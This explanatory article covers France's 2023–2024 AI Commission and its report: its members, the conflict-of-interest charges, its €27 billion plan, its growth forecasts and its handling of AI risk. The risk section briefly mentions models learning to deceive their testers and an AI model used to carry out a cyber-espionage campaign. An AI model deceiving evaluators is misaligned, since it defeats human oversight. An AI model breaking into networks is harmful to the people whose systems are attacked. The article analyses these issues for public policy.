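# France's Artificial Intelligence Commission of 2023–2024 and its report "IA : notre ambition pour la France"

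## Who sat on the commission, and how did it work?

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission was a group of fifteen experts who advised France's government on artificial intelligence (AI) between September 2023 and March 2024. The economist Philippe Aghion and the executive Anne Bouverot chaired it. Its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, made 25 recommendations costing about €27 billion over five years. Critics objected to the report's calm view of AI's dangers and to the commission's members, several of whom worked for companies with a financial stake in the government's decisions.

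### The mandate and its vocabulary

France had an AI policy before the Commission existed. In 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote a report for the government, and President Emmanuel Macron launched a national strategy that funded specialised training, public research and help for private innovation. Both came before ChatGPT, the conversational program that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. In an Ipsos poll a year later, 55% of French people said they were familiar with it.

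Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised a committee on 28 August 2023, at the annual gathering of the employers' federation Medef, and installed it on 19 September. Her office announced it in the press release *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023). The members had six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the national strategy. Borne's office presented the task largely as a matter of sovereignty, for which France had to train more people, invest so that French innovation could compete abroad, and define suitable regulation. The committee had been renamed a "commission" by the time it gave its report to Macron on 13 March 2024.

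Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code. The English edition of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) uses the unfinished sentence "France is a major" to explain how a language model works. The model splits the words into small units called tokens, uses what it has learned from its training data to give each possible next token, such as "country", "player" or "leader", a probability, produces one, and repeats. The report adds that such a model does not understand what the text means.

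A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and often modify. Training a model takes computing power, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The Commission measured this power in "H100 equivalents", each equal to one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time. Evaluation means testing a system for performance, reliability and dangerous abilities.

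Existential risk and systemic risk are easy to confuse. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The members used "systemic risk" to mean a risk to society as a whole, such as job losses or concentrated power. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act was still being adopted when the Commission reported, and the European Parliament voted on it that day.

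### The fifteen members

| Member | Post, as Borne's office announced it |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist of innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President, National Digital Council |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor, adviser on copyright to the culture ministry |
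| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Decathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes (industrial software) |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral AI |
| Cédric O | Consultant, former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director, PRAIRIE (AI research institute in Paris) |
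| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres (trade union for managers) |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

Two of these descriptions omit important affiliations. Julia was chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault, and O (the full surname) was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral. The published report lists only the members' names, without their employers.

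Varoquaux (2024) counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society on the commission, but did not say who belonged to which group. The count appears on a slide in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, prepared for a conference in Shanghai. The members' posts fit it if Bouverot is classed as an executive and Babinet as civil society. Whoever he put in each group, his count gives industry a majority of one.

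Aghion built his career on explaining growth through "creative destruction", the process by which new firms with better ideas displace old ones. In his theory, firms that succeed this way may later block new competitors. The Commission repeated this argument almost in full in its report. It wrote that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft raised American productivity between 1995 and 2005, then grew so large that they discouraged new entrants, and it cited a paper by Aghion and colleagues in support. In the chapter on jobs, it cited another study he wrote with Simon Bunel, one of the Commission's rapporteurs.

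Bouverot holds a doctorate in AI and had run the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators. She later became Macron's envoy for the AI Action Summit of February 2025. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and had become the best-known advocate of open models inside a large company. Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had co-founded Mistral in April 2023, five months before he joined the commission.

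### Weekly meetings and a "majority consensus"

The commission's fifteen members held 23 weekly plenary sessions with fifteen rapporteurs, who did much of the drafting. The commission heard from roughly 600 experts and stakeholders, and another 200 people approached it unprompted. About 7,000 members of the public contributed through Agora, a government consultation app. Because these contributors chose to take part, their answers are a poor guide to what the country thinks.

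The members gave the report and its recommendations their "general approval" and described the recommendations as a "majority consensus". This wording leaves room for disagreement on particular points without identifying them, and the report has no section for dissenting opinions. Four months later, Varoquaux, an academic and co-founder of the open-source software library scikit-learn, still presented the report's conclusions as "our stance", including the proposal for a World AI Organization, an international body that could set binding standards. He argued for open models but also warned about "open washing", the practice of calling a model open while restricting its use. Support for open models on the Commission therefore did not come only from companies that release them.

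The members recorded that they had argued over whether France should build its own systems or use foreign ones, whether open access helps defenders more than criminals, and how far the state should trust private developers. Some members' employers had a direct commercial interest in how several of these questions were answered.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

On 20 December 2023, halfway through the Commission's work, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked the government how a former minister who had joined a company with its own interests could sit on a committee meant to inform public policy (Sénat, 2023). Cédric O was the former minister she meant. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, extended the complaint to Arthur Mensch and to the presence of Meta and Google.

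LeCun and Barral were both employees of very large AI developers, and Borne's office announced them as such. Morin-Desailly and Corporate Europe Observatory objected to their membership of the commission, but neither accused them of any particular intervention.

Mensch's position was more exposed, because he was advising the government on AI policy while his company fought an AI law that was still being negotiated. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on the developers of general-purpose models. Mistral, with 22 employees, got a meeting with the head of the European Commission's digital department within about two months of its creation, and its people dined with Macron at the Élysée. After negotiators cut back most of those obligations in December, Mensch told *Le Monde* that the law was "perfectly manageable for us". The French state also had money in the company.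 Electron Libre, in *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI*, reported that the public investment bank had invested in Mistral's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential.

The serious case is that of O, who was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. The chair of a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 said that O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). His advisory work overlapped with five of the Commission's six months. In 2023 he also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked the draft AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory put his reported gain on the Mistral shares at €23 million.

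The *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) of the HATVP, France's ethics authority for public office-holders, barred O from taking a stake in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or taken decisions about as a minister. The same group wrote, too broadly, that the HATVP had forbidden him to own shares in technology companies. Mistral did not exist when he was a minister. The authority only suggested that he consult it before investing in other digital companies or taking them as clients, but it required him to seek a new opinion before starting any paid activity beyond his consultancy. Morin-Desailly told the Senate that O had never declared Mistral. Whether he had to depends on whether his role there was a new paid activity or only that of an investor or consultant. He did consult the authority about a different company on 10 October 2023, three weeks after he joined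 the Commission, according to the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023). His biography at the Prairie Institute says that he sat on the board of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy.

The limits on lobbying were stricter. Until May 2025, O could not approach the economy, finance or digital ministries on private business. He also could not approach ministers who had served alongside him until three years after they had worked together. The restrictions do not mention the President's office, the European institutions or membership of a government committee. Corporate Europe Observatory describes O as someone Macron listens to, but gives no example of him approaching a ministry that was off limits. It has good evidence of access, but it infers from the timing that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" on the AI Act. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital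 minister, denied in the Senate that private interests had dictated France's position, and left the question of conflicts of interest to the HATVP.

The authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). In February 2026 a member of parliament asked the authority's president, Jean Maïa, about an unnamed former digital minister whose career matches O's. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its own conditions, and he mentioned no finding against anyone.

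O told the May 2026 hearing, under oath, that his views had not changed "one iota" between government and Mistral, but in 2022 he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". His explanation is that the part of the AI Act he opposes, the rules on powerful models as such, arrived only in September 2023. That date is too late, because Parliament had adopted its version in June, and AI Business quoted his objections to it before August in *France: EU AI Act is 'Excessive,' Harms Innovation*. His underlying point is fairer, since nobody was debating rules for ChatGPT while he was in office.

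### Did the recommendations favour members' companies?

The Commission responded that the government had appointed its members in a personal capacity, for their expertise, and that they had worked independently "of the executive and legislative powers". The response did not mention independence from industry. Under French law, as the HATVP quotes it, a conflict of interest includes any interference that could influence *or appear to influence* the impartial exercise of a function. By that standard, it is hard to see how Mensch or O could have been free of one.

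Some of the recommendations suited Mistral. The Commission proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" investment fund and a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France for AI research and development, including training models. Few companies could have made much use of the credit for large models, since only two of the companies in the ranking of leading foundation models that the members cited were French. The members also asked for support for open models, which both Mistral and Meta released. They wanted to add innovation to the mandate of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and to change the makeup of its board. Morin-Desailly had complained in December that O and other members were accusing the CNIL of holding innovation back.

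Other proposals conflicted with the interests of members' employers. The Commission wanted developers to disclose information about their training data, while Mensch was publicly arguing that the AI Act should not force him to reveal business secrets. It wanted competition law to take into account the market power a company could acquire as well as its existing share, and named Google Cloud among three firms able to hinder competition across the sector. It warned that investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic might amount to a form of control. That passage covers only American developers, although Microsoft had announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in February 2024, as the Commission was finishing its work. The largest single item in the spending plan, €7.7 billion for a European chip industry, had no obvious beneficiary on the Commission.

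Overall, the proposals helped a young French developer more than they helped Google or Meta. But Borne had asked the commission to strengthen French innovation against American rivals, and its chair was an economist who had spent decades studying the harm that dominant firms do, so it might well have proposed the same fund and tax credit without anyone from Mistral on it. The report's text alone cannot show whether Mensch and O influenced the proposals. The official list of members called O a "consultant", which made it harder for readers to question his influence.

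### The members since 2024

Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Peter Howitt, his co-author on creative destruction, and the historian Joel Mokyr. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs, which O told the parliamentary hearing had raised €1 billion within weeks "on a simple idea". Mensch's company is now worth more than €21 billion, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026), after Samsung led a €3 billion funding round in September 2026. O is a founder again, and as of May 2026 his company had about thirty people and sold AI products for children's education directly to parents. He told the hearing that he regretted the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include his own line of business.

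## What did it want France to spend, and what was carried out?

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission gave a five-year cost for each of its 25 recommendations. These total €27.4 billion, or about €5.5 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of French public spending. Five items make up four-fifths of the total: chips, digital public services, investment in companies, health, and help for businesses adopting AI.

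| Category | Share | Main items over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and industry | 45% | AI chips €7.7 billion; investment in companies €3.6 billion; computing power €1 billion |
| AI in public services | 35% | Digital capacity of the administration €5.5 billion; health €3 billion; education €1 billion |
| Spreading AI in the economy | 10% | Help for businesses €2.6 billion; culture and media €60 million |
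| Training, research and public debate | 9% | AI teaching in universities and schools €1.2 billion; public research €1.025 billion; vocational training €200 million |
| Governance | 1% | International diplomacy €300 million; evaluation €15 million |

Four recommendations, including support for open models, cost nothing. The largest sum in the plan is €7.7 billion for chips, but the chapter on chips does not explain how the members arrived at that figure. They wanted to support chips for running trained models and chips built into everyday devices. They advised against competing with Nvidia in its existing market, because public money would not be enough without strong demand or an alliance with a large digital company.

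### The growth forecast

The Commission justified this spending by what AI might add to French growth. When software takes over part of a job, the same staff can produce more in a day. The Commission cited an American study in which customer-service agents became 25% more productive when given an AI assistant. In two other studies, ChatGPT raised the productivity of highly qualified staff by 25% to 35% on typical tasks.

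Studies like these cover only a few tasks in a few firms, so the commission used earlier technologies to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. If AI did for France what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matched the effect of digital technology in the United States around 2000, the gain would be 0.8 points. After ten years, GDP would be €250 billion to €420 billion higher.

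The figures are consistent with each other. French GDP was about €2.8 trillion in 2023 and would reach roughly €3.2 trillion a decade later at the Commission's baseline growth rate of 1.35% a year. The range is 8% to 13% of that, or about 0.8 to 1.2 extra percentage points of growth a year. However, the executive summary's claim that growth "could double" is true only at the top of the range.

The Commission expected some delay before AI raised productivity. Electricity did little for early factories, whose machines were lined up along a central drive shaft, until small motors let each machine run on its own and owners could lay out assembly lines. Generative AI should spread faster because it is easier to install. The Commission also expected the boost to growth to be temporary. A company that automates part of its work becomes permanently more productive, but it can't automate the same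 tasks twice. Once every company has automated them, the economy is richer but grows at its old rate.

A lasting gain would require AI to speed up invention. New ideas keep raising productivity, so a tool that helps researchers find them faster would raise the growth rate permanently. The commission cited AlphaFold, which helps scientists study proteins, and GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million new materials. It called the effect on growth "impossible to quantify", partly because someone still has to make and test the materials.

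Even the lower end of the range assumes that France would gain as much from AI as the United States gained from digital technology. By the Commission's own account, France largely missed out on those earlier gains: between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head rose 29% in the United States and 14% in France. The forecast also covers all gains from AI, including those from tools that French companies would have bought without the plan. The return on the €27 billion is only the additional gain that the plan would produce, which the Commission did not estimate.

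### Aghion and Acemoglu

In spring 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that about 20% of American work, by value, was exposed to AI, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that work within ten years, which is less than 5% of the economy. If AI cuts the cost of the automated work by about 15%, productivity rises by roughly 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 points a year. On the French baseline, that is worth about €22 billion in 2034, less than a tenth of the Commission's lower figure.

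Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They repeated the historical comparison, then put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the inputs. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for its own system, while thousands of companies can share one language model. Aghion and Bunel took higher values from other studies. Acemoglu's savings figure rests on early experiments with fairly easy tasks, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. He also left out scientific breakthroughs, which he did not expect to affect output much within ten years.

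The technology has since improved in ways that support Aghion's view, but French companies have been slow to use it. Today's models can do much longer and harder work than the 2022 and 2023 models tested in the early experiments. But *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, concluded that AI's spread through the economy had not accelerated as hoped. In July 2025 the government estimated that only 13% of small and medium-sized French companies had adopted AI. Adoption rates do not measure output, so they cannot settle the argument, but they suggest that the Commission's timetable was optimistic, since its ten years of faster growth began in 2024.

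### The investment gap and the "France & AI" fund

In 2022 investors put $2.8 billion of venture capital into AI in France, compared with $56.8 billion in the United States. Allowing for the difference in wealth, the Commission judged French investment to be three or four times too low. It asked for at least $8.4 billion a year, and suggested $15 billion if France wanted to be among the leaders.

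That allowance exaggerates the gap. The American economy was about nine times the size of the French one in 2022, so to match American investment relative to the size of its economy, France would have had to invest a little over $6 billion, roughly double what it did.

The Commission's long-term remedy was to redirect household savings. French households held just over €6 trillion, and moving 0.1% to 0.3% of it each year would be enough. The Commission suggested changing the tax advantages of life insurance, a common way of saving in France, so that more of the money went into innovation. It also wanted a single European capital market, which the European Union had first planned in 1999.

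For the short term, the commission proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, to open by the end of 2024, with €7 billion from companies and €3 billion from the state. It would invest in other funds, invest directly alongside them, and lend to firms for digital projects. Companies would also pool business data for some of these projects. The commission calculated that 250 large French companies could supply the private share at around €25 million each. Only the state's share would count as public spending, which presumably explains how the fund fits within a budget line of €3.6 billion.

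### Thirty thousand chips

The Commission worked out a target for computing power from the number of companies it hoped France could support by 2026:

- 5 companies training new foundation models, with 2,000 H100 equivalents each, half for training and half for running the models
- 50 companies adapting existing models, with 200 each
- 1,000 companies only using models, with 10 each

Each of the three lines comes to 10,000 chips, so France would need 30,000. This was 3% of Nvidia's forecast production for 2024, the same as France's share of world GDP. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 21 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Running 60% of the time, they would use about as much electricity in a year as 50,000 people.

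The Commission based its figure for training on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. It estimated that training the model's three versions took the equivalent of 100 H100 chips for just over four months, and assumed that the next generation would need ten times as many. This was modest even in 2024, when Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 such chips. The Commission noted Meta's plan and warned that one or two centres for a digital giant would double the Commission's target.

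Developers have since planned much larger projects. The Cour des comptes describes a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus, a joint venture between the public investment bank Bpifrance, an Emirati fund and two leading AI companies. That is 67 times the Commission's 21 megawatts, though the ratio overstates the difference if the campus figure includes cooling. The European Union also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. France aims to increase its public high-performance computing capacity sixfold, to 1.2 exaflops (1.2 billion billion calculations a second), with a new supercomputer, Alice Recoque, due from 2026.

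The Commission's target was low because it counted only what French companies would need. Investors in large data centres build for customers in many countries, and France attracts them with its plentiful low-carbon electricity, an advantage the Commission itself had noted.

To bring private data centres to France, the Commission proposed simpler procedures, help with grid connections and a public guarantee that someone would use the capacity. The tax credit for rented computing power had the same aim, since it covered only data centres in France.

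### Data and researchers

The proposals on data would cost little because they mostly concerned rules. Since 2018, European law has generally let organisations process personal data without prior permission, as long as they follow the rules and answer for breaches. France kept prior authorisation for much health research, and a project that departs slightly from a standard method can need up to three approvals. The Commission wanted to abolish these approvals. It also wanted to change the mandate and board of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, give it more resources and have it reply faster. These changes would cost €16 million.

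The benefit could be large. The Commission cited a new type of antibiotic that scientists discovered with an AI system trained on fewer than 40,000 results. But it acknowledged that technology is making it easier to identify people in anonymised data. This is a reason to check sensitive projects before they begin, and the Commission did not explain how later checks would make up for the lack of earlier ones.

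The commission proposed a €35 million platform where archives, publishers and AI developers could agree on terms for using cultural data. France's National Audiovisual Institute holds 47.85 petabytes of material, about 100 times the size of Common Crawl, a partial copy of the web. This material could help models perform better in French, where they are weaker than in English, but international agreements prevent France from simply opening the collection.

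The "AI exception" for public research would cost €1.025 billion. (The English edition of the cost table mislabels this line.) According to the Commission, paperwork takes at least a third of a public researcher's time, and private salaries are commonly ten times higher. The exception would be an experiment with guaranteed response times, salaries above €80,000 without special procedures, and easier part-time work for companies. The Commission also wanted to at least double public funding for AI research. Research Professional News' *Government committee recommends rewriting civil service rules for AI specialists* noted an awkward consequence of the exception, that the state would pay AI scientists more than their peers.

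### What the government did

On 21 May 2024 Macron announced €400 million for nine "AI clusters", university centres for research and training. The clusters predated the Commission, although the announcement looked like a first instalment of its plan. The government committed the first money at the end of 2024, about three years after it first announced the clusters. The audit office puts their budget at €360 million, down from an original €450 million.

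A committee of ministers, the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, launched a new phase of the national AI strategy on 6 February 2025. Its priorities were computing power, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy systems. The government's press kit, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), put investment in research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion.

Three days later, on the eve of the AI Action Summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. This is four times the cost of the Commission's plan, but it consists mostly of private pledges for data centres, including €30 billion to €50 billion connected with the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. None of it is for training teachers or equipping hospitals. In a committee session at the Assemblée nationale after the summit, a speaker asked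 how the government would follow up on the commitments.

The audit office's review shows what had become of the main proposals by November 2025:

| The Commission's proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| "France & AI" fund; life-insurance tax changes | The state rejected both, but Bpifrance is to put €10 billion into AI by 2029 |
| €7.7 billion for AI chips | €25 million for new chips and related software in the 2025 phase; a separate electronics programme also supports the sector |
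| €5.5 billion for the administration | No money from the AI strategy since 2023; small projects continued |
| €2.6 billion to spread AI in business | €10 million in the 2023–2025 phase; the *Osez l'IA* plan followed in July 2025 |
| A mission to attract AI talent | The auditors were still recommending one |
| Easier access to data | The auditors listed it among five challenges that policy had not adequately addressed |

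The results in public administration were particularly poor. An assistant for staff at public service counters gave poor answers and could not reliably trace its sources. The state's digital directorate later built a shared service called Albert, which gives other departments access to open models, and more than 200 public digital products use it. The tax credit on computing power is not among the measures that the auditors list for the 2025 phase.

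Overall spending fell far short of the Commission's figure. For 2023–2025 the government budgeted €1.055 billion for the AI strategy, a third less than it had promised in 2021. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The auditors calculated that commitments averaged €280 million a year, about a twentieth of what the Commission wanted, and found that the amounts announced for the next phase were lower still. The Sénat puts the cost of the national strategy at €2.4 billion. A wider count, which covers AI projects across the state's France 2030 investment programme, puts commitments at €3.4 billion by the end of 2024, an eighth of the Commission's plan.

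It is harder to tell how much of this the Commission caused. Bpifrance's €10 billion matches the size of the proposed fund, and the joint venture for the 1.4-gigawatt campus resembles the Commission's idea of using public support to attract private data centres. The audit office notes the match in size but does not claim that one led to the other. Other measures clearly had earlier origins. The Commission itself had listed the new supercomputer, under the name "Jules Verne", as a planned project. Of the sums announced in 2025, €100 million for cloud services and €70 million for computing came from an existing programme, and €40 million for university chairs had been postponed from the previous phase.

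The French government's *Osez l'IA* most closely matches the Commission's wish to bring AI into ordinary companies. It includes 300 "AI ambassadors", subsidised advice, and a target of 80% of small and medium-sized companies using AI by 2030. Yet its foreword presents it as the last part of the strategy that Macron launched in 2018.

In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the €109 billion with the auditors' findings. The auditors did record progress, noting that France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index in a year. The start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, far below the Commission's minimum.

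## How did it treat the risks of AI, and does its reasoning hold?

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission discussed the dangers of AI early in its report, under the title "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". Its members answered the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant."

### Trains, electricity and three kinds of risk

The commission began with 2023 surveys in which 77% of French people called AI a real revolution and 68% wanted a pause in its development, as did 79% of Chinese and 74% of American respondents. It saw this as the usual reaction to a new technology. Some people once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers. That fear was unfounded, but railways did cause serious accidents, and governments had to respond. Around 1900, people worried about electrocution in the street. In both cases, society dealt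 with the real dangers and kept using the technology.

The comparison with trains doesn't show whether the fear of AI is justified, because by the Commission's own account some of the old fears were right and others wrong. Railway engineers could also learn from each crash and build safer trains, whereas nobody would be left to learn from the kind of accident that people who worry about extinction have in mind.

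The Commission sorted the risks of AI into three groups:

- **Imperfection.** Many AI systems work with probabilities and sometimes give fluent but false answers. An American lawyer relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The Commission expected technical progress to remove some of these faults, but not those that come from biased or false training data.
- **Malicious use.** Criminals already used generative AI to make convincing forgeries. The Commission saw no reason why AI should permanently favour them over the people who protect the public, provided the protectors adopted it too. It also thought that generative AI made weapons no easier to produce than an online search did.
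- **Systemic risks.** AI could transform or eliminate some professions, and a few countries, companies and individuals could end up controlling the most advanced systems.

A figure beside the text adds "critical emergent behavior" without defining it. Researchers usually use "emergent" for abilities or behaviour that appear as models grow, without being trained for. An example would be a model that learns to deceive its testers. Such behaviour is one of the main concerns about losing control of AI, but the chapter does not discuss it.

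The report gives existential risk four sentences, at the end of its group of systemic risks. The members wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity as a whole. In their view, such prospects were "still hypothetical", might never come about, and could not be the "alpha and omega" of France's approach. But they called for vigilance, saying France needed institutions able to respond and the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems.

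The Commission was right about the AI of March 2024. But the people warning about extinction were mostly worried about systems that developers might build later, and calling those systems hypothetical doesn't answer that concern. A government needs some idea of how likely extinction is and how early it would have to act to prevent it, and the Commission offered neither. It also set the threshold for danger too high, at superiority in *all* tasks. A system far better than people at breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it were bad at most other tasks.

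The report's policy conclusion is better than its argument for it. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% could agree that this risk shouldn't dominate policy and still want the state to monitor it.

### Machines that surpass humans, gradually

Later in the same part of the report, the members asked whether France should prepare for an AI "smarter than us", and this time they answered yes. They expected models to become factual, to reason, to do mathematics and to understand the physical world. They thought AI systems would probably support people "continuously and in every task" by the end of the decade. They expected robots to take longer because tasks that are easy for people are often the hardest for machines, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988. Their example was the self-driving car, which had been postponed many times.

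The two chapters don't contradict each other outright. Machines could overtake people in many areas without overtaking them in all, and overtaking them need not endanger anyone. But the first chapter plays down existential risk because AI has not surpassed humans, while the second predicts that it will do so in one area after another. Given that prediction, the first chapter's reassurance depends on the members' belief that "superiority will not be sudden".

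They gave no evidence for this, saying only that it was true "in all likelihood", and some of their own arguments count against it. In their chapter on growth, they argued that AI might speed up invention. Two weeks after the report came out, Aghion told a parliamentary hearing that AI "can improve itself" (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). He meant this as a reason to expect more growth. But if AI can speed up research, it can also speed up AI research, and progress might then become much faster than the members assumed.

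Gradual change would help only if somebody measured it and could act on the results. It would also bring a danger, because people could hand more and more decisions to the "powerful personalized assistants" that the Commission predicted without ever choosing to give up control. The chapter describes a bad future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place and a few companies take most of the wealth. It leaves out weapons and loss of control, although it forecasts more capable machines than any other part of the report.

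### Open models and the RAND study

The Commission concluded that open foundation models pose no "significant additional risk compared with closed models", although anyone can download an open model, including people who want to misuse it.

The commission found no evidence that open models were worse for biological or cyber risks. It accepted that they cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But it argued that restricting new models would not remove the danger, because models with these abilities were already widely available online and users could bypass some of the safeguards in closed models. It also argued that openness lets outsiders inspect a model, adapt it to their own language or trade, and start companies without paying to train a model from scratch.

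Openness is also a matter of degree. A developer needs a system's code, its trained parameters and a permissive licence to reuse it, and must also know the training data and methods to inspect it properly. Meta's Llama 2 was downloadable, but its licence excluded services with more than 700 million users.

For the claim about biological weapons, the Commission cited one study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, which Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in January 2024. Small teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, with seven weeks and at most 80 hours of work per person. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts then scored how feasible the plans were. The difference in scores between teams with and without a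 language model was not statistically significant.

This was a careful study of a narrow question. It had so few teams that it could have missed a modest effect, and it tested only planning, not laboratory work, using models from 2023. The RAND researchers left open whether later models would help more. They also compared teams with and without a model, whereas the Commission needed a comparison between open and closed models. An open model is no worse than a closed one if neither helps an attacker, but once models do help, the study doesn't support the Commission's conclusion.

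The evidence has moved in that direction. In May 2025 the American developer Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. The British government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that the best models outdid experts with doctorates at solving problems in laboratory experiments. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model to carry out most of a cyber-espionage campaign. In government tests in 2026, leading models broke into simulated company networks without human help.

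This evidence contradicts the premise that a model is no more use than a search engine, though it doesn't show that anyone has built a biological weapon with a model's help, and writing a good protocol falls far short of carrying it out. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block users and repair a safeguard that fails. Once strangers have downloaded a model, nobody can do this or recall the model. The Commission's argument that restrictions come too late holds for abilities that open models already have, such as writing propaganda, but not for dangerous abilities that so far exist only in closed models.

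### Fifteen million euros for evaluation

The members said it was "essential" for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems. They put the cost at €15 million over five years, about 0.05% of the plan. They set aside slightly more for changing the rules on personal data, and four times as much for AI in culture and the media. Britain had started a testing body in 2023 with £100 million.

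The sum may be small partly because the French Artificial Intelligence Commission expected a market to pay for most of the testing. The EU AI Act would require checks on "high-risk" systems, and sellers would want certificates to set themselves apart from competitors. The state would help set standards and strengthen the bodies that carry out the checks. This arrangement suits a hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray software is reliable, but it is a poor way to find out whether a new foundation model can help someone make a weapon, because no customer is paying for that test.

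The chapter on evaluation mostly concerns products of the first kind. It discusses what counts as reliable AI in medicine or unbiased AI in recruitment. It calls red teaming, in which independent testers attack a system to find its faults, "very promising", but notes that experts had not agreed on how to do it thoroughly. The chapter sets out no separate programme for the vigilance about advanced systems that the members had promised in the earlier chapter.

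The Commission also advised against concentrating enforcement of the AI Act in a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'". It argued that regulators of finance, health or data protection know their own markets, and that a single office would discourage them from learning about AI. Two months earlier, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), from the think tank Institut Montaigne, had called for a French AI authority and an evaluation centre. The Commission's case is sound for products that fit into an existing sector, but general-purpose models do not, and the banking regulator has no particular reason to test them for biological risk. The Commission did want the sector regulators to share stronger testing facilities, which would have partly solved this problem.

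France then set up something close to those shared facilities. At the end of January 2025, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It brings together the state's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security runs it with the economy ministry. It is meant to study systemic risks to national security, support regulators and test how well models perform. Institutes from several countries, including France, published joint tests of AI agents in July 2025.

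INESIA is not a regulator and has no separate legal existence, so it depends largely on its four members for staff and money. This arrangement gave France an evaluation body quickly, but INESIA has to compete with its members' other work for staff, and testing the newest models takes both specialists and computing power.

### The Pause IA critique and other objections

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, answered the Commission with *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). Volunteers spent about 400 hours on it, and fourteen experts reviewed it. It makes seven charges.

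One correct and easily checked criticism is that the Commission confused two public texts from 2023. It described 60 experts and celebrities who had urged the world to take the danger of human extinction by AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. That description matches a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. But the footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published that March by another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, which called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The figure of 60 fits neither text, since hundreds of people signed the first and thousands the second.

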